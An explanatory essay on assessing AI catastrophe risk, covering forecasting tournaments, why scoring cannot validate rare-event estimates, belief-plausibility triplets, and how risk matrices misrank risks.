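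The top row offers some support for using words, since the official table reduces accuracy by less than 1% for all forecasters together. The real loss is probably larger, because the method assumes that readers know the range behind each word and take its midpoint, and most of the readers Wintle and colleagues studied did not. However, nobody in the tournament chose between words, so the study measures what is lost when someone rounds a number and doesn't show how people forecast when they think in words from the start. Friedman and colleagues reply that to choose a term from an official table, an analyst must already have decided where her judgement falls on the number line.

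After allowing for forecasting skill, Friedman and colleagues found that education, numeracy and style of thinking made no detectable difference to how much forecasters benefited from using precise numbers. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, benefited more than the others did. These findings are encouraging for organisations that want their risk assessors to use numbers.

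It is less clear that the result applies to AI catastrophes. The average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed, whereas an AI assessment may cover events years away. The evidence is also mixed for low probabilities. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. In the published results, this is true of superforecasters. Rounding their forecasts below about 14% to 7% raised their error by 86% on average. Among all forecasters, the same rounding raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the rounding improved both the average and the median. Many people's lowest estimates were evidently too low. Precision at low probabilities clearly helped only forecasters with proven skill, which nobody has in forecasting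 AI catastrophes.

### What forecasters say about an AI catastrophe

The most elaborate attempt to forecast such events is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to human extinction. The 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another.

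Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold difference. The AI experts disagreed even more with one another. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more, which is 48 times as high. Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

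The Institute then tried an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who were concerned about AI worked with sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Lohn (2026) reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.25 and the sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold gap. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

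If a regulator set a risk threshold of 1%, one estimate would put the risk at 25 times the limit and the other at a tenth of it. Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because two reasonable formulas give answers that differ about eightfold. The ordinary average is 12.6%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 1.6%.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

The groups' accuracy so far might help show which one to believe. The outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

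| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying each column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

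*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which forecasters made the same mistake. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

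More recent forecasts of benchmarks have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by 421 people, most of whom expected AI to advance quickly and saw a real chance that it would end badly. Their median forecasts for two of five benchmarks were almost exactly right. Their forecast for Cybench, the set of hacking tasks that SaferAI uses in its risk models, was too low, at 62% against a best result of 82%. They did worse on events outside the benchmarks, where they erred in both directions, and a risk assessor needs forecasts of effects in the world. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They expected three AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans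 to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Even short-term forecasts can be out of date within weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

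The same panel had estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. The median estimate was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with AI, appeared in November 2026 (Euronews, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*, 2026). Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the proof alone doesn't discredit the panel.

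The question, however, counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, mainly because of that rule. His forecast will earn an excellent score even though AI had done the mathematics a year before the deadline. Anyone who uses such scores to judge forecasters of AI risk should check whether the question covers the event they care about.

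The record suggests that estimates that assume slow AI progress are too low, but it does not show which of the two groups is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. An example helps explain why. Suppose a sceptic's 0.1% comes from a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by a 0.2% chance that it does so. If events convince her that powerful AI is certain, her estimate only doubles to 0.2%. To get near 25%, she would have to change her mind about what powerful AI would do, and a benchmark score provides little evidence about that.

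### Why scoring can't settle a one-in-a-thousand estimate

An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to score the forecasts, so suppose 2100 arrives without one. The sceptics' estimate of 0.1% would then have a Brier score of 0.000001, far better than the 0.0625 for the concerned group's 25% (lower is better). But even if 25% was correct, there was a 75% chance of no catastrophe. By Bayes' theorem, this outcome multiplies the odds in the sceptics' favour by only 0.999/0.75, or about 1.33. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be correct would end up 57% confident in the sceptics' number. Between estimates of 0.1% and 1%, the odds would shift by less than 1%.

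Researchers usually test probability forecasts by scoring many of them together. If none of about 300 unrelated events happens, they can rule out a probability of 1% for such events, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Researchers might collect that many questions about bank failures or coups, but not about AI catastrophes, which are few and related to one another. Even with enough questions, a good overall score would show only that the forecasts were accurate as a set, and the AI forecast could still be a bad one.

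Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives less than 1%, so G reports a risk of one in a million as one in a hundred. The true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 100%. They find that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the better Brier score.

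Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. F and G differ only on a fraction ε of events, and on those the expected difference in Brier score is about ε². The average difference over all events is therefore about ε³, or one in a million. Luck makes individual scores vary far more, by about 0.3. Averaging over N forecasts reduces this variation to 0.3/√N, which becomes small compared with ε³ only when N is around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

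However, these figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so that one forecaster's luck doesn't cancel the other's. If they answered the same questions, they would have identical scores on 99% of them. The expected difference per question would be ε³/3, with a standard deviation of about ε²/√3, and the number needed for 95% confidence would be roughly

N = (1.645 × √3 / ε)² ≈ 81,000

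The logarithmic score gives a similar number. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough to detect overestimation. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call the overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". This makes no practical difference for AI catastrophes, because nobody has a thousand comparable questions with known answers.

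They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while someone who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event receives almost no penalty. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of her range of estimates, which a few high values can pull well above the median, as in the hospital example. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the estimate is for, since the mean is the correct figure for calculating expected harm.

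### Are the probabilities only guesses?

The scoring problem is part of a broader argument by Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate risk by induction from similar past events. Car insurers do this, and changing the set of drivers they compare might alter their estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

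Researchers can also estimate some risks by deduction from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from giant asteroids, though none has struck in human history, because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with size and can calculate how much energy would wreck the climate. No such theory exists for AI risk, which depends on technical progress and how governments respond.

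The remaining kind of support is the forecaster's track record. It can justify trusting someone who won't or can't explain her reasoning, but only on the kind of question she has answered before. An excellent election forecaster would persuade nobody that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that without any of these kinds of support, the probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

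They object to extinction forecasts only when governments use them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, because a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could accept. They don't object to these forecasts as research or as a guide to private decisions. They also think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, since a forecaster can build up a track record on them.

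Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the lack of comparable cases is strong for extinction and weaker for more ordinary harms, and they say that this lack is a matter of degree. Analysts have records of ransomware attacks, so SaferAI's estimates of cyberattack damage have some support from past cases, even if the adjustment for AI is a judgement.

Their claim that extinction estimates are probably too high is less convincing. They suggest that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. But they don't discuss reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a political principle, and an assessor who wants the best estimate has to correct for errors in both directions.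 The forecasters' clearest errors about AI progress so far have been underestimates.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman discloses that she works for the forecasting platform Metaculus. She first argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, discuss what governments should do if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret in different ways.

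She also thinks numbers help people reason about events that have no clear precedent. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would go up to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would go up only to 10.2%. The numbers show that the two also disagree about how likely events are that would come long before any extinction.

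The example supports her case in a way she may not have intended, because the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance that it causes extinction, already gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. That is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million, so at least one of the three figures has to change. Nobody could have noticed the problem if she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead.

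Hickman's real-world example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, news reports and officials said that Russia probably wouldn't invade, that an invasion was a "distinct possibility" and that it would not happen. The Metaculus community's forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A reader could follow those numbers much more easily than the headlines. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of geopolitics, where invasions have many precedents, so the example doesn't answer their objection to estimates of extinction risk.

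Hickman wants people to stake their reputations on short-term questions about AI, so that others can stop trusting those who are consistently surprised. This is a good way to choose forecasters of AI progress, but it may not help in choosing between estimates of extinction risk, because the XPT found that accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to long-run beliefs.

Her reply shows why the estimates are worth writing down, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is mainly about accuracy and justification. One can consistently accept both, because a group can use its numbers to find out where its members disagree and still refuse to base a law on the average of those numbers.

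### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the problem is that a single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. He recommends reporting separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence.

He explains it with the example of estimating how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star on the next roll when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

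- The *Belief* in a star is the share of the evidence that supports it. One side out of six certainly has a star, so the Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- The *Plausibility* of a star is whatever the evidence does not rule out. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- The *probability*, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 50 percentage points, represents ignorance. If you looked at the other sides of the die, all three numbers would be the same.

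Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is

p = C / (C + N)

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and p is 1/3. Because I does not appear in the formula, very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, since 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003). The first is like having seen every side of a four-sided die, one with a star and three blank. The second is like having seen one star and three blanks on a die with a thousand sides.

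| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |

The distinction helps someone decide what to do next. More research can't improve the estimate for risk A, so any further money should go to safeguards, but a little research might completely change the estimate for risk B.

It is much less useful to someone who needs one ranking. By Belief, risk A is 250 times as large as risk B. By Plausibility, B is about four times as large as A. By probability they are equal, but only because the formula assumes that the unknown 99.6% divides in the same proportion as the known 0.4%. Splitting the unknown share equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe is just as easy to defend, and would give B a probability of 49.9%.

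Anyone ranking a long list of risks, such as the 24 in one survey of 272 experts, would therefore have to choose a rule first. Ranking by Plausibility puts the least-studied risks at the top, many of them with values near 100%. Ranking by Belief puts the same risks at the bottom until there is evidence for them. Either rule involves a judgment about how to treat ignorance, which the decision-maker might have preferred to make openly. A risk threshold has the same problem. If the limit is 10%, risk A exceeds it, but whether risk B does depends on the measure used, because its Belief is far below 10% and its Plausibility far above.

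Lohn uses the triplets to reinterpret the 250-fold gap. If the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.001 and 0.25, yet both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. This is mathematically possible, but nobody asked the participants the extra question that would test it. Lohn reads the participants' arguments as a sign that the concerned group had more Belief than the sceptics.

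Combining several experts' estimates requires another choice, which is how to handle conflict between them. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance for both, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If both instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. They then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

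So "15%" and "20%" can combine to anything from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which AI experts who have read the same papers don't have. To combine their estimates, Lohn suggests a method that works more like an average.

He acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice with Belief than with probability. His aim is clearer communication, and he wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability alongside the two new questions. The method has little downside as an addition to probability, but if it replaced probability, decision-makers would have no common measure for comparing risks.

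### Do words avoid false precision?

A verbal rating also rests on a judgement of likelihood, so replacing uncertain numbers with words does not remove the uncertainty. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. The 30% was a guess. The verbal advice rested on the same guess, but Kennedy could not tell from it how pessimistic the Joint Chiefs were.

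Critics of numerical risk estimates also make implicit estimates of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. That figure makes their position clearer than the word "negligible" would.

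Verbal estimates could hide the 250-fold gap between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%, because both count as "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale.

Tournament data show that the complaint about false precision is partly right. Rounding made most geopolitical forecasts less accurate, which it would not have done if the extra detail were only noise. But it often improved ordinary forecasters' lowest probabilities, so some of that detail was false. It did this by replacing numbers like 1% with 7%, a correction that a reader who sees only "remote" can't make. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the tournament study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real" but that using too few categories loses information, and that the best forecasters lose the most.

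A number can still impress readers more than it should. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people tend to trust a quantified risk more than a described one, because numbers usually come from some method. A range such as "about 1 in 1,000, but possibly as high as 1 in 50" doesn't look like a measurement, and a regulator with a limit of 1% can see that the risk might be above or below it. Whoever chose Anthropic's more modest-looking "very low" must also have ruled out some probabilities, surely 50% and presumably 10%, but readers can't find out whether 1% was one of them.

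## How can a risk matrix put risks in the wrong order?

Once an assessor has settled on a likelihood, she can combine it with severity in a risk matrix. Some organisations number the matrix's categories and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Take a matrix whose bands are a factor of ten wide on both sides:

| Category | Likelihood (events per year) | Severity (deaths per event) |
|---|---|---|
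| 1 | 0.0001–0.001 | 1–10 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.01 | 10–100 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1 | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 0.1–1 | 1,000–10,000 |
| 5 | 1–10 | 10,000–100,000 |

Suppose harm A happens 0.09 times a year and kills 90 people each time, while harm B happens 0.11 times a year and kills 11. A is in likelihood category 3 and severity category 2, so it scores 3 × 2 = 6. B scores 4 × 2 = 8 and ranks higher. But A's expected harm is 8.1 deaths a year, and B's is about 1.2. Ranking a smaller risk above a larger one is called a rank reversal.

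B happens only 22% more often than A, but that is enough to put it in a higher frequency band. A kills eight times as many people, but both risks get the same severity score because 11 and 90 deaths fall in the same band. Because of this range compression, the matrix ranks B above A based on a small difference in frequency, despite the much larger difference in severity.

Adding the category numbers gives 5 for A and 6 for B, so the order is still wrong. Multiplying them can cause much larger errors. The severity scale could be extended to category 7, for events that kill 1 million to 10 million people. A catastrophe with a frequency of 0.0003 a year and 3 million deaths has an expected harm of 900 deaths a year and would score 1 × 7 = 7. A harm with a frequency of 0.03 a year and 300 deaths has an expected harm of only 9 deaths a year but would score 3 × 3 = 9, so it would rank above a catastrophe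 with 100 times its expected harm. Multiplied scores favour risks in the middle of both scales over risks at the ends, such as AI catastrophes.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox worked out what a matrix needs if its ratings are to agree, as far as possible, with likelihood multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument step by step, with both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditions are:

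- *Weak consistency*: every risk rated "high" is larger than every risk rated "low". "Medium" may overlap with both.
- *Betweenness*: a small rise in likelihood and severity can't take a risk from "low" to "high" without passing through "medium".
- *Consistent colouring*: risks of equal size get the same rating. Cox requires this only for the "high" and "low" cells, because no matrix can achieve it everywhere.

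A risk matrix cannot order risks correctly everywhere because of the shape of its cells. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.12 for 0.2 × 0.6, 0.3 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.2, and on a graph these points lie on a curve that slopes downwards. The cells have horizontal and vertical sides, so the curve has to cut through some of them.

Under weak consistency, a "high" cell can't share a side with a "low" one. Suppose a three-by-three matrix divides each scale into equal thirds, and the centre cell is "high" while the cell to its left, with lower severity, is "low". A risk with likelihood 0.66 and severity 0.33 is then rated "low", even though its product (0.22) is larger than that of a "high" risk with 0.34 for both (0.12). The bottom row and left column can't contain a "high" cell either, because their cells extend down to zero and so include risks smaller than some "low" ones. A matrix therefore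 needs at least three risk levels.

For a three-by-three matrix with three levels, the conditions leave only one possible arrangement:

| Likelihood | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one arrangement of ratings that meets the conditions, with "low" in the left column and bottom row, "high" in the four cells at the top right, and "medium" elsewhere. The small matrix that rated the hospital shutdown "medium" breaks the betweenness condition. It rates "unlikely, minor" as "low" and "likely, serious" as "high", and those two cells touch at a corner. A risk would jump straight from "low" to "high" if its likelihood rose from 0.66 to 0.67 and its severity from 0.33 to 0.34.

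The permitted arrangement is awkward for AI because it rates every risk in the bottom third of the likelihood scale "low", however severe it is. A 10% chance of the worst possible catastrophe gets the same rating as a 10% chance of a minor nuisance. The arrangement can also put risks in neighbouring levels in the wrong order. A risk with likelihood 0.95 and severity 0.32 has a product of 0.30 but is rated lower than a risk with 0.35 for both, which has a product of only 0.12. The first is "low" and the second is "medium".

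Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They don't necessarily rank the other pairs wrongly. If risks were spread evenly over the permitted three-by-three matrix, about 12% of pairs would consist of a "high" and a "low", whose order is certain. About 43% of pairs would share a rating, so the matrix wouldn't rank them. The rest would be on neighbouring levels, where the higher-rated risk is usually larger but a user can't be sure.

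### When the ranking is worse than chance

Cox's most serious finding concerns risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the frequent harms tend to be mild and the rare ones severe. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a two-by-two matrix. A risk is "low" if both its frequency and its severity are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose the dividing line on each scale is 0.5, and every risk's frequency and severity add up to 0.75:

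| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every "medium" risk on this line is smaller than every "low" one. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a "medium" and a "low" risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

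The result depends on frequency falling in a straight line as severity rises, which makes their product, the expected harm, largest in the middle of the line. If frequency instead fell tenfold whenever severity rose tenfold, all the risks would have the same expected harm and no order would be wrong. A negative correlation can therefore make the ranking worse than chance, but does not always do so.

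Likelihood and severity are probably negatively correlated among AI risks. AI-assisted fraud happens every day and usually costs its victims money, while an engineered pandemic would kill huge numbers of people but has never happened. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in most fields, because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious harms. The way people list risks strengthens the correlation, because they tend to leave out harms that are both rare and mild, and a harm that was both frequent and severe would already have prompted action. The correlation could weaken if more capable models made severe harms more common.

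To see how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking. Range compression was severe, since the "low" risks differed by up to a factor of 1,000. But the matrix didn't place any of the twelve at a higher level than an infection with a greater risk. Vatanpour and colleagues got reversals only after adding four artificial infections, generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were "medium" with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real infection, the TT virus, was "low" with a risk of about 3. They concluded that the problem is real but was limited in this case. With only twelve infections, and severities based on judgement, the test can't show how common reversals are elsewhere.

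### How labels change the order

If the categories are only words, even the numbers attached to them are arbitrary. Relabelling the top category can reverse a ranking by averages, as it did for the three assessors who rated two scenarios from 1 to 5. It can also reverse a ranking by products. Suppose one harm is in likelihood category 5 and severity category 1, and another is in likelihood category 2 and severity category 3:

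| Labels for the five categories | Frequent, mild harm | Less frequent, more serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

The frequent harm ranks lower under the first set of labels and higher under the second. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes both sets among the labelling schemes it reviews. Both keep the categories in the same order, which is all that an ordinal scale requires, so there is no reason based on the scale to prefer either. Krisper remarks that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but that doing so seems reasonable once the words have numbers. He also warns against schemes that start at 0. In these schemes, a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood category would score zero regardless of how many people it killed.

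The second set is a better choice when every band is the same factor wide. Each label is then a power of two, and multiplying powers adds their exponents:

2ⁱ⁻¹ × 2ʲ⁻¹ = 2ⁱ⁺ʲ⁻²

Here i and j are the category numbers for likelihood and severity. Multiplying the doubling labels therefore gives the same ranking as adding the category numbers. The frequent harm has a sum of 6 and the more serious one has a sum of 5.

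### Thirty papers from the oil industry

These problems also occur in matrices that engineers recommend to each other. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) searched a database of petroleum-engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept those from 2000 onward that demonstrated a matrix and promoted it as best practice, then removed repeated examples, which left 30.

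All 30 matrices broke at least one of Cox's rules, and eight could rate a rare but enormous loss below smaller ones. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is rated "medium" and a 45% chance of losing $25 million is rated "high", although the first has the larger expected loss ($12.5 million, compared with $11.25 million). This happens partly because the top loss category has no upper limit. In one typical matrix, it covers every loss above $20 million, so a loss just over that threshold falls in the same category as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo blowout.

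A drilling paper had used that matrix for three possible accidents, and Thomas and colleagues scored it in two ways. In most of the 30 papers, higher numbers mean higher likelihood and severity, but in five, lower numbers do. Thomas and colleagues chose the dollar losses below to represent each category.

| Accident | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rank if 6 is worst | Rank if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
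| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 3rd (2 × 6 = 12) | 1st (5 × 1 = 5) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 2nd (3 × 5 = 15) | 3rd (4 × 2 = 8) |
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 1st (5 × 4 = 20) | 2nd (2 × 3 = 6) |

The usual scoring ranks the accidents in the reverse of their order by expected loss. Numbering the same categories from the other end moves the blowout from last place to first. If the scores were added instead of multiplied, the direction of the numbering would not affect the ranking.

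The order also depended on where the category limits were set. The well-control problem ranked first when each limit on the probability scale was 2.15 times the one below it, but the loss of drilling fluid ranked first when the factor was 2.25. Neither factor has a better scientific justification than the other.

The review's evidence on how people choose categories is weaker. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of the likelihood ratings were in the middle categories. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that people avoid extremes. But the middle three of five categories would contain 60% of the ratings if people used all five equally, and for severity the share was only 52%. Many of the accidents may also really have had middling probabilities.

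### What a single cell leaves out

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods, one of which his own research group is developing. Several of these problems matter particularly for AI.

A risk matrix cannot record uncertainty about an estimate. The hospital assessor was 90% confident that the rate lay between 0.001 and 0.1 shutdowns a year. That range covers two whole tenfold bands, and her median of 0.01 is exactly on the boundary between them, but she must choose one band. Krisper points out that a tiny change at such a boundary can move a rating from 2 to 1, which halves a score calculated by multiplying ratings.

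A risk matrix can rank frequent harms too low when its top frequency category has no upper limit. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, so the larger spill ranks higher because it is more severe, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. In AI risk assessment, a top category of "more than once a year" would give four fraudulent emails a year the same frequency rating as 40 million.

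A risk matrix can also rank a frequent, small loss above a rarer, larger one that adds up to more. In Krisper's example, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. With four categories on each scale, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane scores 4 × 1 = 4, but the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. Krisper puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres, so he understates the gap between them.

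Severity may be uncertain too, and Cox argues that nobody can then categorize it objectively. For example, hospital attacks might occur 0.01 times a year and usually cost €50 million, but one in 200 might cost €20 billion. An assessor who enters the usual cost ignores the rare disaster. If she instead enters the worst cost with the frequency of *all* attacks, she gets an expected harm of €200 million a year, when the true figure is about €1.5 million. Listing the two outcomes as separate risks with separate frequencies avoids both errors.

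However, splitting a risk can make it rank too low. According to the international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users can't add up the ratings in a matrix, so no number of "low" risks makes a "medium" one. If an assessor divides a catastrophe with a frequency of 0.02 a year into ten equally likely routes, each has a frequency of 0.002 and falls one likelihood band, even though the total danger hasn't changed.

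### How people read a matrix

Most criticism of matrices is mathematical, and few researchers have tested how people use them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either on a five-by-five matrix or in a short text. The likelihood categories came from the UK's National Risk Register, where each is about five times as probable as the one below. Participants then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

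In the first experiment, participants averaged 7.6 correct answers with the standard matrix and 7.2 with text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged slightly more, 7.75, with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. In the second experiment, some participants saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The first group averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18, and the second averaged 10.4. The second group still did better when Sutherland and colleagues excluded the questions it could answer directly from the labels. People evidently find it hard to remember that a step from 2 to 3 means "five times as much".

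The participants read ratings made by others, so the experiments don't show whether new labels would help assessors choose the right category. Participants also saw at most two risks at a time, whereas an AI risk assessment may contain dozens. Most had little experience with matrices, and those who had some did relatively well with the standard format.

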